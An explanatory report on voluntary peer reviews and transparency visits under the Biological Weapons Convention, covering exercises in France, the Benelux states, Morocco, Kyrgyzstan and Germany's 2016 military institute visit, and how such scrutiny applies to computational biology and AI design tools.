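# Voluntary peer review and transparency visits for computational biology under the Biological Weapons Convention

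## The treaty, the voluntary visits and computational biology

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now binds 189 countries, called "states parties", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). States parties that suspect another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The treaty has no inspectors and no verification, which is a binding system for judging whether states comply.

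Since 2013, some states parties have invited foreign experts to review their laws and visit their laboratories. The organisers had in mind physical sites with equipment such as freezers, fermenters and air filters. A growing share of biology now happens on computers, where researchers use AI models to propose new proteins and even whole viral genomes. Visiting experts would be looking for work that the treaty forbids, so whether they could learn anything reliable about computational biology depends first on what the treaty's prohibitions cover.

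### What Article I forbids

In Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. They make the same promise about weapons, equipment and means of delivery meant for hostile use of such agents. The article does not list forbidden agents. A state may lawfully hold anthrax bacteria, for example, if it does so for a peaceful purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

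Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who writes a series of reports from the treaty's meetings, explains in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the rule bans everything relevant to the treaty unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. He adds that the rule keeps the ban up to date because it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

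Doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in doses of billionths of a gram. A firm that supplies hospitals is well within the treaty, but a ministry with kilograms of the toxin in cold storage would have difficulty justifying that quantity as medical. The type of agent matters too. A vaccine institute has good reason to keep the anthrax strain that kills local cattle, and much less reason to keep one that somebody has altered to resist treatment. Purpose is harder to judge. Scientists expose animals to airborne anthrax to learn whether a vaccine protects them, and a weapons programme could run the same experiment in the same chamber to learn how well its weapon works.

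Visitors to a laboratory can see its equipment but not the purpose of the work. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) distinguish capacity (buildings, tools, money, people) from capability (knowledge) and intent. Capacity is often the easiest to observe, but it proves little by itself. They give the example of Fort Detrick in Maryland, which once housed the American biological weapons programme. It has far more capacity today and uses it for peaceful research. They call intent perhaps the most critical factor and also the most difficult to assess, though they hope that patterns of activity over time can reveal it.

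Article I does not list research among the activities it prohibits, and the things it covers are mostly physical. On an ordinary reading, a file that holds the genome of a virus is not a biological agent. However, a state that commissions the file as a step towards making a weapon is developing a weapon, and so breaks the treaty, while a state that commissions it to prepare a vaccine does not. Quantity is almost irrelevant, since one copy of a file is as useful as a thousand, so the judgement depends on type and purpose.

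### What states report about themselves

The closest thing the treaty has to routine oversight is a set of yearly forms called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which states parties introduced in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Two of the forms matter most for visits.

In the first part of Form A, a government names each laboratory with maximum containment, the level for the most dangerous germs, and gives its funders and field of work. A state with no such laboratory reports the highest containment level it has. In the second part, the government describes the aims, budget and contractors of its biodefence programme, which covers research on protection against biological weapons. For each main biodefence facility, it also reports the laboratory floor area at each containment level, the number and professions of the staff, the funding sources, the publication policy and the agents under study.

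In Form E, the government states whether it has legislation, regulations or other measures on the Article I bans, on exports and imports of micro-organisms and toxins, and on biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft or misuse). It also states whether anything has changed since the year before.

Only 54% of states parties submitted their forms in 2023, according to Espona's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, a 2024 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That was an improvement on earlier years, but some returns were incomplete, and some were inconsistent from one form to the next. The Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's four-post secretariat in Geneva, has no mandate to assess the forms, and some states keep theirs from the public, so a false entry could go unnoticed for years.

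### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991, states set up an expert group, known as VEREX, to look for workable ways of checking compliance. Stiefel and colleagues recount that the experts listed 21 measures, including interviews, audits of records, visual inspection on site and monitoring of scientific publications. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

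Visits were in dispute from early on. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998) has the heading "Voluntary Visits" in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. Another of the group's drafts distinguishes a visit from "an investigation of a non-compliance concern", which a state would request if it suspected a violation. By the spring of 2001, the chairman's compromise text provided for "randomly-selected transparency visits" to facilities that states had declared. States that joined the protocol would have been obliged to receive these visits when selected.

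The United States rejected the text in July 2001 and the talks stopped. According to Stiefel and colleagues, a central argument against the protocol was that its measures were not feasible and would do little for compliance. The term "transparency visit" is still used, but it now refers to a visit that a host offers voluntarily.

### One laboratory, four kinds of scrutiny

People who write about the treaty use "declaration", "peer review", "visit" and "inspection" loosely, but the terms mean different things. If a government runs a biodefence institute that tests anthrax vaccines, for example, how much an outsider can conclude about the institute depends on which of the four has taken place.

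| Kind of scrutiny | What happens at the institute | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nobody comes. An official enters the institute's staff, floor area, funding and work in Form A and sends it to Geneva. | The government that fills in the form |
| Peer review exercise | Foreign experts study how the state regulates and supervises laboratories. They may read laws and forms in a ministry and then tour the institute as one example. | The inviting state, which picks the topics and the guests |
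| Transparency visit | Foreign experts come for the institute itself. They walk through it, question the staff and compare what they find with the declaration. | The inviting state, which also picks the rooms and papers to open |
| Inspection | Inspectors arrive under rules that the members accepted beforehand. The institute may shield secrets but cannot turn the team away at will. | The agreed rules, which the BWC does not have |

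Hosts of a visit or an inspection often use managed access, which means showing enough to answer a question while protecting the rest. For example, they may escort visitors, black out lines in a document, or let people read a file without copying it.

In practice, the categories in the middle two rows of the table overlap. Espona notes that states have never agreed on definitions for these terms, and counts six peer review exercises between 2013 and 2022, following a French proposal in 2011. Two of these, in Germany in 2016 and Georgia in 2018, centred on a single facility, so they were also transparency visits as the table defines them. In all six, the organising state controlled the focus, the participants and the access, which is the critics' main complaint.

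### What a computational group looks like

A computational group is a research team that mainly runs models and analyses data, with little or no laboratory of its own. A typical group might have a dozen people on one corridor of a university or company. Several trained as biologists and learned to program later, others are machine-learning engineers with no laboratory experience, and someone manages the data and computing accounts.

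Their main instrument is a biological design tool, an AI model that predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The best-known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence. Other models work in the opposite direction, proposing sequences that ought to have a shape or function the user describes.

Most of the computing happens elsewhere. The group may own a few racks of servers in a machine room, or it may rent servers by the hour from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, in which case the machines can be in another country and serve many other customers. Either way, the system normally keeps a job log, a record of which programs ran, when, for whom and for how long. Most of the data come from public archives such as the Protein Data Bank, which holds more than 200,000 measured structures. Some come from private measurements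 that the group may guard closely.

Training a model on such data produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers the model uses to compute its outputs. Depending on the model, the file may take up less than a gigabyte or around a hundred gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive and anyone with access can copy it. Many groups download weights that another team has published and adjust them with their own data instead of training a large model themselves.

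The output of a run is text. It may contain ten thousand candidate sequences, each with a score, which the researchers filter down to a few dozen worth testing. Someone then uploads the chosen sequences to the website of a DNA synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it to a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical biological material. The wet lab might be in the same building, at a partner university, or at a contract firm that nobody in the group has ever visited. Its staff put the DNA into cells, measure what the product does and send back a spreadsheet of results, which the group uses to improve the next round of designs.

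This hand-off matters a great deal to an outsider because it creates orders, invoices and shipping records at other firms. It often creates a screening result too, because many synthesis companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Before the hand-off there are only files, and a visitor touring the corridor sees desks and screens.

The CBM forms suit such a group badly. It has no containment laboratory, so it has no place in the first part of Form A. If biodefence money pays for a substantial part of its work, the government ought to list it in the second part, with a laboratory floor area of zero. Stiefel and colleagues write, in passing and without an example, that a malicious actor could now design a novel deadly agent on a home computer. To turn that design into a weapon, someone would still have to make the agent, find out whether it works, and produce and deliver it.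 But the early work no longer needs the buildings that Form A was made to record.

### Where the treaty's talks stand

After the failure of 2001, verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. The Ninth Review Conference, one of the meetings that states parties hold about every five years, put it back in 2022 by creating the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Every state party may take part, and the group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. Its seven topics include transparency and compliance. The conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group missed that date.

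Even the text under negotiation contains no inspection scheme. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair submitted that October, states would set up another group to develop compliance and verification measures. The new group would consider on-site and remote methods, mandatory declarations, and ways to investigate allegations. It too would work by consensus, and it would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner.

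By February 2026, CBW Events had reported a clear consensus that this successor group should exist, but delegations disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted verification to concentrate on Article I, which contains the bans, and Article II, which requires states to destroy or convert old stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted to include Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful purposes. Delegations argued over the words "possible legally-binding measures", since some hold that a verification system must be legally binding to be effective. There was also strong opposition to listing the various proposals for voluntary transparency measures.

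The August 2026 session settled part of this. The chair opened it by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any seen in nature. On the last day, the Dutch facilitator proposed a list of topics for the successor group. The list followed Article I: prohibited activities, then agents and toxins with their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the morning meeting. That afternoon they also accepted a compromise paragraph on confidence-building measures and voluntary transparency measures, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

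According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the secretariat calculated that 93.5% of the draft now had formal or informal agreement. This figure makes the talks look closer to completion than they are. All of the agreement is provisional, and no state has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole report fails. The unresolved points are also among the oldest disputes, such as how far exporting states may refuse to transfer technology. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but also reports that the United States held up several passages in August.

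The tenth session, the last before the group's mandate runs out, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding" and states would be back where they were in 2021. A deal would give states a forum for negotiating verification, but it would not yet give them any measure to apply.

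Voluntary visits have a modest place in these plans. In the October 2025 draft, states acknowledge that such activities are no substitute for verification but could inform the talks about it, and they would set up an online platform to collect the lessons. The draft also encourages states to try out compliance measures with the industries concerned and report their findings to the new group.

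## Reviews of national systems: France, the Benelux states, Morocco and Kyrgyzstan

Four of the six peer review exercises covered how a whole country carries out the treaty through its laws, licences and the ministries responsible for them. France held the first in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Benelux states) reviewed one another in 2015, and exercises followed in Morocco in 2017 and Kyrgyzstan in 2022. The method came from the international campaign against money laundering.

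### A method from financial regulation

France brought the idea to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in December 2011. In a three-page paper, *A peer review mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2011), it invited debate on the mechanism but did not ask the conference to adopt it. France modelled the mechanism on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Task Force's members review one another, and France argued that this had helped them carry out recommendations they had written themselves.

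*A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Revill 2013), a UNIDIR study funded by France, explains how the Financial Action Task Force's reviews work. A government that joins makes a written commitment at the political level. Two months before a visit, it must complete a questionnaire on its laws and how it applies them. The reviewers then assess the country against a written list, which at the time had 40 recommendations on money laundering and nine on terrorist financing. They must establish whether the necessary laws are in force and whether they work. The whole review takes six or seven months.

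France kept the written statements and the visiting team of national experts, and left most other decisions to the host state. A state would request its own review, then decide whether to publish the report and how to respond to it. A small group of interested states could begin, perhaps with the incentive that only participants would see one another's reports. Reviews would cover national legislation, biosecurity, codes of conduct for scientists and operational planning. France presumed that they would exclude Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy old stocks.

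They also wrote that reviews would "help allay any doubts that States might have concerning non-compliance". That is hard to reconcile with leaving out Article I, because a government that suspects its neighbour of making weapons will learn little from a good report on the neighbour's laboratory licences.

The French credited many of their ideas to Richard Lennane, then head of the treaty's Implementation Support Unit. Revill quotes Lennane's argument that biodefence is the field where lawful work can become unlawful almost overnight. Lennane had made the more pointed suggestion that states with declared biodefence programmes take turns visiting one another's facilities and compare what they saw and heard with what the host had declared.

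Lennane also divided compliance into two kinds. The first is compliance with the treaty's prohibitions, which means never making biological weapons. To confirm this, outsiders have to prove a negative. The second is compliance with its positive obligations, such as passing laws against biological weapons, preventing their transfer and cooperating on peaceful biology. Outsiders can check much of this by reading the laws and asking who enforces them.

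Revill's own design gives more weight to the positive obligations. Every review would have a basic module on laws and regulations, which a few legal experts could carry out. They would be chosen partly for their knowledge of the host's type of legal system. A more ambitious host could add modules on export controls, biosafety and biosecurity, education, disease detection, international cooperation, or the oversight of research. The review would have six steps: preparation, site visits, analysis, a round of clarification with the host, discussion and publication of the report at a meeting of states parties, and follow-up. Revill wanted the discussion in open session because peer review carries no sanctions and depends on embarrassment. The study's table lists "It is not verification" as both an advantage and a disadvantage.

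Two of Revill's conditions proved difficult to meet. Reviewers need agreed criteria, and the BWC has no counterpart to the Task Force's list of recommendations. Hosts also need a reason to take part, and Revill saw a warning in the African Union's reviews of how its members govern themselves. Many governments had joined expecting money to fix whatever the reviewers found, and a participant at a later conference complained that none was coming. Revill thought such disappointments could keep other states away.

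### Paris, December 2013

France tested its peer review proposal on its own national system from 4 to 6 December 2013. Espona's account of the exercises, which draws largely on the hosts' own papers, lists experts from nine states: Canada, China, Germany, India, Mexico, Morocco, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experts began at the Foreign Ministry and finished at the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a think tank.

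French officials explained how the country decides who may work with dangerous pathogens and under what controls, how it licenses exports of biological materials and equipment that have both civilian and military uses, and how its institutions train people in biosafety and biosecurity. The guests then visited a unit at the Pasteur Institute that responds to biological emergencies, and an animal health laboratory in Maisons-Alfort, just outside Paris. They went to see whether the rules worked in practice and to talk with people who had to follow them.

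In a questionnaire at the end, the guests said the laboratory visits were particularly useful and agreed that the exercise had strengthened confidence among those present. Some wanted to hear from more ministries, while others would have preferred fewer topics in more depth. Several states asked for more detail on French legislation. Some participants doubted that peer review would be of much use to the BWC and said they would prefer a formal verification system.

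These answers are evidence of what the guests thought of their three days in France, but much weaker evidence about French pathogen control. In 2011, France had suggested that reviewers might follow a detailed method fixed in advance, but Espona describes no such method in the pilot, and no standard that France had to meet. The clearest finding was that each state carries out the treaty in its own way, with different agencies making the decisions, which makes a common standard harder to write.

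France announced the pilot at the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva the following Monday. Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The 2013 Meeting of States Parties* (2013) that several Western delegations supported peer review, while Iran and other non-aligned states warned against relying on it. Guthrie cautioned against seeing these as two opposing camps, since many states wanted both verification and voluntary assessments.

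### The Benelux states check one another's forms, 2015

The second exercise built on the French pilot, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI noted. It was more demanding in that the three Benelux states started from documents they had already sent to Geneva, their confidence-building measures for 2015. Between June and November, experts from each country assessed the other two countries' Form A, on laboratories and biodefence programmes, and Form E, on legislation. They then met to clarify uncertain points and visited places named in the forms.

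Such close reading is rare. Shearer's *BWC confidence-building measures*, which draws on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, lists the lack of analysis among the factors that have limited the forms' value. The Benelux experts read one another's written accounts critically, then made a visit to check them against what the three governments called the "on-site reality".

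The visits took up three days in November:

| Date | Country | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Belgium | Centre for Applied Molecular Technologies, part of the Defence Laboratory Department, in Brussels |
| 17 November | Luxembourg | National health laboratory in Dudelange; Institute of Health in Esch-sur-Alzette |
| 27 November | Netherlands | Organisation for Applied Scientific Research in Rijswijk; National Institute of Public Health and the Environment in Bilthoven |

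The reviewers came from the three countries' defence, health and foreign ministries. According to Espona, most had helped to write their own country's forms. People who have written the forms know which questions are easy to answer vaguely, so they were probably good reviewers. But they were also colleagues from close allies, and nobody from outside the Benelux took part.

The three governments reported afterwards that their biosafety standards were adequate and that laboratories were applying them. Their approaches to biosecurity differed in some respects, and they argued that this was partly because a laboratory's function determines which security measures are necessary and feasible. They also said that the feedback had made their forms more accessible and relevant. For future visits, they suggested meeting beforehand to identify the issues that needed attention, and some participants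 wanted more time for discussion.

The written assessments are not openly available, and the published account contains only general statements of satisfaction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visits led to any corrections in the forms. An example of a discrepancy would have been the exercise's most valuable result. If an expert had found a laboratory with twice the declared staff, or a defence contract missing from the list, other states would have learned how far they can rely on such forms and which entries to question first.

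The exercise still has the clearest method of the four. The host made a written claim, and reviewers from outside the host government read it closely, asked questions about it and then visited to check it. Reviewers need something like this sequence if they hope to test a statement and not just hear a presentation.

### Morocco, May 2017

Morocco held the first exercise outside Europe, from 9 to 11 May 2017, and it was much larger, with about 60 participants. The 16 international experts came from ten countries, including China, Gabon, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and from the treaty's Implementation Support Unit. The Moroccan side included officials from the health, interior, trade, defence and agriculture authorities, as well as two national biosafety associations. The European Union funded the exercise.

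After a day of presentations on pathogen handling, disease surveillance and export controls, the experts spent two days visiting five institutions in Rabat and Casablanca: the national food safety institute, a company's animal vaccine plant, a hospital, the National Institute of Hygiene and the Pasteur Institute of Morocco. These visits showed them a range of settings where dangerous microbes are found, from patient samples to production lines. They had less than half a day for each site, which is enough time to see whether a storeroom has a lock and a register but too little to study the register's contents.

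The results were more specific than in Paris. According to Espona, the presentations covered what Morocco still lacked as well as what it had. The experts recommended that Morocco draft a list of dangerous materials, set up a structure to coordinate its ministries, develop a national programme for carrying out the treaty and run an awareness campaign. Morocco published these recommendations, which suggests it wanted more than praise. A year after the exercise, on 10 and 11 May 2018, the National Institute of Hygiene and the US State Department held a seminar in Rabat to turn them into an action plan.

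That seminar is the best example of follow-up from the four reviews. It is not evidence that Morocco carried out the plan, though, and Espona warns that it is often unclear whether hosts of such exercises fill the gaps their guests identify.

The organisers also had an interest in the outcome, since one stated aim was to broaden support for peer review, which the European Union was both promoting and funding. Morocco concluded in its paper that the exercise had helped to establish peer review as "an accepted standard under the BWC". This was optimistic, given what had happened a few months earlier at the Eighth Review Conference in November 2016. There, 13 states had proposed a sentence encouraging others to organise or join voluntary transparency exercises, but the final document did not include it.

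### Kyrgyzstan, August 2022

The Kyrgyz exercise had the longest preparation but did not include a laboratory visit. In October 2021, Kyrgyz officials met the Implementation Support Unit and other organisations in Geneva. They went over the earlier exercises and discussed goals, documents, guests and a facility to visit. From 16 to 18 August 2022, 28 Kyrgyz representatives received experts from Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia, the United States and Uzbekistan at Issyk Kul, a lake in the east of the country. Eight international and regional organisations also sent representatives, and the European Union again provided the funding.

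The government hosted the review because it was drafting a biosafety law and wanted advice. The visiting officials from Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had probably faced similar problems in replacing Soviet-era rules, since their countries are also former Soviet republics. Participants shared documents, heard presentations on Kyrgyzstan's situation and then compared practices.

Participants in the exercise received advice on Kyrgyzstan's draft law, particularly on combining its provisions to cover everything the BWC and related agreements require. They also mapped each institution's responsibilities, which showed where formal coordination could improve. The exercise helped Kyrgyzstan identify what help it needed and prepare an official request for assistance under Article X, the treaty's article on peaceful cooperation. This is close to the incentive Revill had in mind, in which a state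 reveals its gaps and gets help with them.

A planned visit to the city laboratory in Cholpon-Ata did not take place. UNIDIR notes this in its table of the exercises without giving a reason. The cancellation may not have mattered much for advice on a draft law, but no guest could check whether any laboratory followed the rules already in force. The findings therefore rest on what Kyrgyz officials said and on the papers they handed out.

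Espona ends a 2024 list of the exercises with the Kyrgyz one and calls it the last to date. One exercise took place each year from 2015 to 2018, and the Kyrgyz exercise followed a gap of almost four years that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Implementation reviews and the Latin American visits

Other groups of states were trying similar approaches under different names. In 2010, Canada had proposed compliance assessment, in which states would submit national declarations on how they carry out the treaty, and Switzerland and the Czech Republic had joined it. In December 2015, according to CBW Events' *The 2015 Meeting of States Parties* (2015), the United States announced "implementation reviews" with Canada, Chile and Ghana. Mexico also took part in these reviews.

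These five states combined the declarations with visits. They agreed on a report format, completed and exchanged their reports, and then travelled to one another's capitals and facilities. Reports from Washington, Ottawa, Accra and Santiago reached the Eighth Review Conference in 2016. Espona notes that the six peer review exercises varied too much to compare easily, and suggests that states develop standard templates for future ones. With a common format, a reader can at least see which of the five states' answers lack detail.

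Spain and a group of Latin American countries organised visits focused on biosafety and biosecurity. In 2015 they visited 20 laboratories in Ecuador alone, more than the 14 sites that foreign experts saw in all six peer review exercises combined. In their 2017 report, they mention some domestic results, including a national biosecurity plan in Chile. Chile and Spain had proposed in 2016 that such visits could also cover science and technology and help for victims of an attack.

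At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, France and its partners proposed holding regular meetings to exchange lessons and creating a compendium of all voluntary exercises. The online platform in the Working Group's 2025 draft derives from that proposal.

### Who took part

Espona counts 43 states parties that took part in at least one of the six exercises, fewer than a quarter of the treaty's members. Most attended once or twice. The United States went to every exercise except the closed Benelux one, and Germany and the United Kingdom each took part in three. States from all five UN regional groups attended, though those from the northern hemisphere did so more often.

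It is not always clear how the organisers chose their guests. China attended the reviews in Paris and Morocco, and India attended the one in Paris, so the guests were not all Western allies. However, Russia, Iran and Cuba, which have all criticised peer review, are not on any of the participant lists. Their absence hardly matters if the host wants advice on a draft law. It matters more if the host wants to reassure states that suspect it, because the participants who were reassured mostly worked for governments that already had few suspicions.

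### Rules for microbes, and work without any

Biosafety and biosecurity were on the agenda in all four national reviews. The French review also focused on export control, the Kyrgyz one on legislation, and the Benelux one on legislation and military biodefence research. Nothing in Espona's account suggests that reviewers in any of them examined software, datasets or computer models. The centre for molecular technologies in Brussels very likely used computers to analyse genetic sequences, but no host made such work a subject of review.

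The dates explain much of this. Only the Kyrgyz exercise took place after July 2021, when DeepMind publicly released the code of AlphaFold, its protein structure model. Earlier hosts had little reason to think that somebody might do the most sensitive part of the work on a computer.

A more lasting reason is that the rules under review are also based on physical objects. France's licensing system controls who may handle dangerous pathogens. A computational group that handles none would not need a licence, so a reviewer who followed the licences from the ministry to the laboratories would never reach it. The list of dangerous materials that experts recommended to Morocco has a similar limit. It would cover a vial of a listed virus, but not obviously a file with the sequence of a virus that nobody has made yet. The export session in Paris dealt with materials and equipment, but a researcher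 can send a design abroad as an email attachment.

The Benelux method needs a declaration to test, and Form A has little room to describe a computational group. The reviewers would first have to ask the group to write a declaration stating, for example, which models it runs, who pays for the work and where its designs go for testing.

Some methods from the four reviews would work for computational biology with little change. Training would be the easiest to review, since visitors can ask a programmer about the misuse of biology as well as they can ask a microbiologist. Reviewers could also read a country's laws to see whether the ban on developing biological weapons covers somebody who only designs an agent on a computer, and whether export rules apply to files. An exercise like the Kyrgyz mapping of responsibilities could show that the health ministry supervises laboratories, the science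 ministry funds computing, and nobody supervises biological design. Experts could learn all this in a conference room in three days, and their findings would help a government draft a law.

Such a review would still be about the state's rules. The guests could not learn from it what a particular group had designed in the past year, or for whom. To learn anything about that, experts have to visit a single institute and ask to see its work, as Germany allowed at a military laboratory in Munich in 2016.

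## Germany 2016: a visit to a military biodefence institute

The Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich is the German armed forces' main centre for medical biodefence. Its scientists develop tests for anthrax, plague and other diseases that an attacker might spread, so they keep many of the microbes that weapons developers would want. In August 2016, Germany invited experts from other states parties into the institute for two days and asked them to judge whether its work complied with the treaty, including Article I, which France had expected peer reviews to leave out.

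Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, took part as an independent observer. Lentzos (2016), in *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence*, describes the visit almost room by room. She favours such visits, and the German ministries that organised this one gave her permission to write about it, but she also reports that some rooms were locked and that a document never arrived.

### An open invitation and a public declaration

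In May 2016, the German Foreign Office wrote to all states parties. Earlier hosts had mostly invited a few friendly states, according to *Herausforderung „Biosicherheit & Gesundheitsschutz“* (Passoth and Hoberg, 2017), an article in a German military medical journal. Hoberg, a lieutenant colonel in the defence ministry, briefed the visitors himself, so the article gives the hosts' view.

Many states applied, but Germany limited the group to 20 and tried to balance the treaty's three regional groups. The name badges showed 21 nationalities, counting Lentzos. The countries represented included Algeria, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Uganda, the United States and Yemen, but not Russia or China.

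Germany planned for ten "visitors", who would examine the institute as biologists, and ten "monitors", mainly diplomats and arms control officials, who would observe the exercise. Espona, drawing on Germany's working paper, counts only four biology experts among the ten visitors and calls the other six "expert observers". Lentzos adds that two monitors switched groups, so 12 people toured the laboratories with her.

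Germany encouraged everyone to read its latest confidence-building forms beforehand. It had declared five biodefence facilities, with the Munich institute first. The entry contained several statements that a visitor could try to check:

- The institute had 65 staff: 20 scientists, 39 technicians and six administrators. Of these, 41 were military and 24 civilian.
- It had 1,325 square metres of laboratory, with 1,258 at biosafety level 2 and 67 at level 3. At level 3, staff work behind an airlock because the microbes can cause severe disease.
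- Its work over the previous 12 months had led to 36 publicly available publications.
- It worked with microbes in risk groups 1 to 3, which excludes the most dangerous group, and had done no outdoor experiments with airborne agents.
- Its tasks included building "sequence data banks and tools for forensic typing". Forensic typing means comparing the genome of a microbe from an outbreak with stored genomes to find out where it came from.

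The last task is largely computer work. The declared scientific disciplines ranged from veterinary medicine to epidemiology but did not include bioinformatics or computing.

### The rules of access

The hosts explained the rules on 2 August, the day before the site visit. Escorts would stay with the visitors at all times. Nobody could film, photograph or record sound, and visitors had to leave their electronic devices in storage before entering the laboratories.

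Within those limits, they could look at rooms, equipment and installations. They could ask to see paper documents, including those classified "restricted", the lowest of Germany's four grades of secrecy. They could look briefly at laboratory journals, in which scientists record their experiments, but could not copy them or study them in detail.

The institute's staff would decide on access case by case. They could refuse for reasons of national security, biosafety or data privacy, or because the request involved unpublished results or ongoing work. If they refused, they would explain why and offer an alternative.

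These exceptions were so broad that staff could have used them to withhold evidence of a forbidden project, which would consist almost entirely of unpublished results and ongoing work. Staff seem to have made little use of the exceptions. Apart from a few rooms closed for asbestos removal, Lentzos reports no room that the hosts refused to open.

The organisers had modelled the rules on chemical weapons inspections, so visitors also had some of the tools of a formal inspection. They could interview staff, and a record would be kept, though German criminal procedure gives interviewees the right to remain silent in certain situations. Visitors could also check the building's position by GPS and ask escorts to take photographs, which the hosts would keep.

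### 3 August: briefings and sixty rooms

At the barracks, a German official explained the aims of the exercise to a room of about 40 people before the participants saw any laboratories. The first aim was to demonstrate that the institute was "in full compliance" with the treaty, so the visitors knew from the start what conclusion their hosts hoped for. The other aims were to show that visits can demonstrate compliance and that a military facility can be open without endangering its security.

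The institute's director, Lothar Zöller, then described its work and mentioned 18 people on fixed-term, externally funded posts in addition to the 65 declared staff. Nobody seems to have asked why the declared total excluded these posts, which would have raised it by more than a quarter. The institute also kept 2,339 strains of microbes that require biosafety level 3, all in freezers. Another speaker explained that under German law, a laboratory needs a licence to work with pathogens and may transfer them only to other licence holders.

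After lunch, the monitors stayed for more presentations while the visitors split into two teams of six. One team came mostly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries. The other had four Western members and two from Eastern Europe. Lentzos started with this second team. Four of its members worked in national defence laboratories, so they knew what such a facility normally looks like.

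The visitors were to walk through the whole facility, about 60 rooms, in roughly an hour. They began at the far end of the basement, where the first two doors were unexpectedly locked. An escort went to have them opened while the visitors continued down the corridor. When the visitors came back, one door was still locked, so the escort went to fetch the keys. Both rooms were ordinary storerooms. Inspectors who suspected something would probably have left a colleague at the doors.

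The 13th door, also locked at first, led to the air filters and emergency generator for the level 3 laboratory. Further along, the visitors saw machines for copying and sequencing DNA, a refrigerator containing toxins, and freezers with DNA, strains and blood serum. Four rooms were off limits because of asbestos. The building dated from the 1930s, and the laboratories were converted offices.

The visitors asked about small inconsistencies. One asked why a room for copying DNA had a biohazard sign, and the host explained that staff also prepared samples there. Another had noticed a level 2 sign on a room without a biosafety cabinet, the ventilated workbench that such laboratories normally have. The host replied that nobody was doing research in the room at the time, and that the institute labelled such rooms this way to stay flexible about how it used them.

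The hosts had covered the nameplates on the doors to protect personal data, and Lentzos later noticed that many uniforms had no names either. As a result, the visitors could not easily match the people they met with the names on the institute's publications.

Upstairs, the team looked into about 20 more laboratories and preparation rooms, which held incubators, centrifuges, freezers and other standard equipment. During the whole tour they saw only four or five people working in the laboratories.

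The two teams then took different approaches. The mainly Western team chose to stay in a meeting room and ask about oversight, procedures and paperwork rather than spend more time in the laboratories. Lentzos left at this point to join the other team, so her account of what the first team read comes from what its members said the next day.

The second team toured the laboratories again with a talkative host. He opened refrigerators to show the vials inside, explained how people could misuse the autoclaves (steam sterilisers), and showed the visitors a sample laboratory book with results, comments, dates and signatures. He mentioned that the institute had more than 400 strains of anthrax. Lentzos found the mood of this tour more educational and less like an inspection.

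### 4 August: inside the high-containment laboratory

The next morning, both teams gathered in the control room of the level 3 laboratory. Two visitors put on overalls, double gloves and hoods with their own filtered air supply, then went through the airlock with three members of staff. The others watched through a window and on a monitor while a senior scientist explained the safety systems. The pressure is lower inside the laboratory than outside, so air flows in rather than out, and filters clean the air twice before it leaves the building.

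The visitors asked whether anyone could enter at night, whether a system logged each entry, whether there had ever been a serious accident and how staff reported incidents. Lentzos includes few of the answers.

This laboratory took up only a twentieth of the declared floor area, but it contained the institute's most dangerous strains. Only two visitors entered it, and they told the group it looked like a standard laboratory of its kind. Lentzos does not mention anyone comparing the strains with an inventory. The two visitors could have tested the records by picking ten entries at random and asking to see the matching vials.

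In the afternoon, the institute showed both groups its mobile laboratory, which fits into 10 to 15 boxes of about 30 kilograms each. Staff had used it in Guinea between March 2014 and May 2015 to test more than 5,800 samples during the Ebola epidemic. This was good evidence of peaceful work because the laboratory had supported a treatment unit of Médecins Sans Frontières, an independent medical charity whose staff could confirm what the laboratory did there.

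### One hour to reach a verdict

The visitors had an hour to agree on their assessment. After the hosts left, the leader of the mainly Western team chaired the discussion while Lentzos observed. The visitors generally agreed that "everything was normal" and matched the declaration. One participant said that the quantities were no problem, but that somebody could misuse the types of pathogens the institute held. Others replied that they had seen no sign of work on a weapon or a means of delivery.

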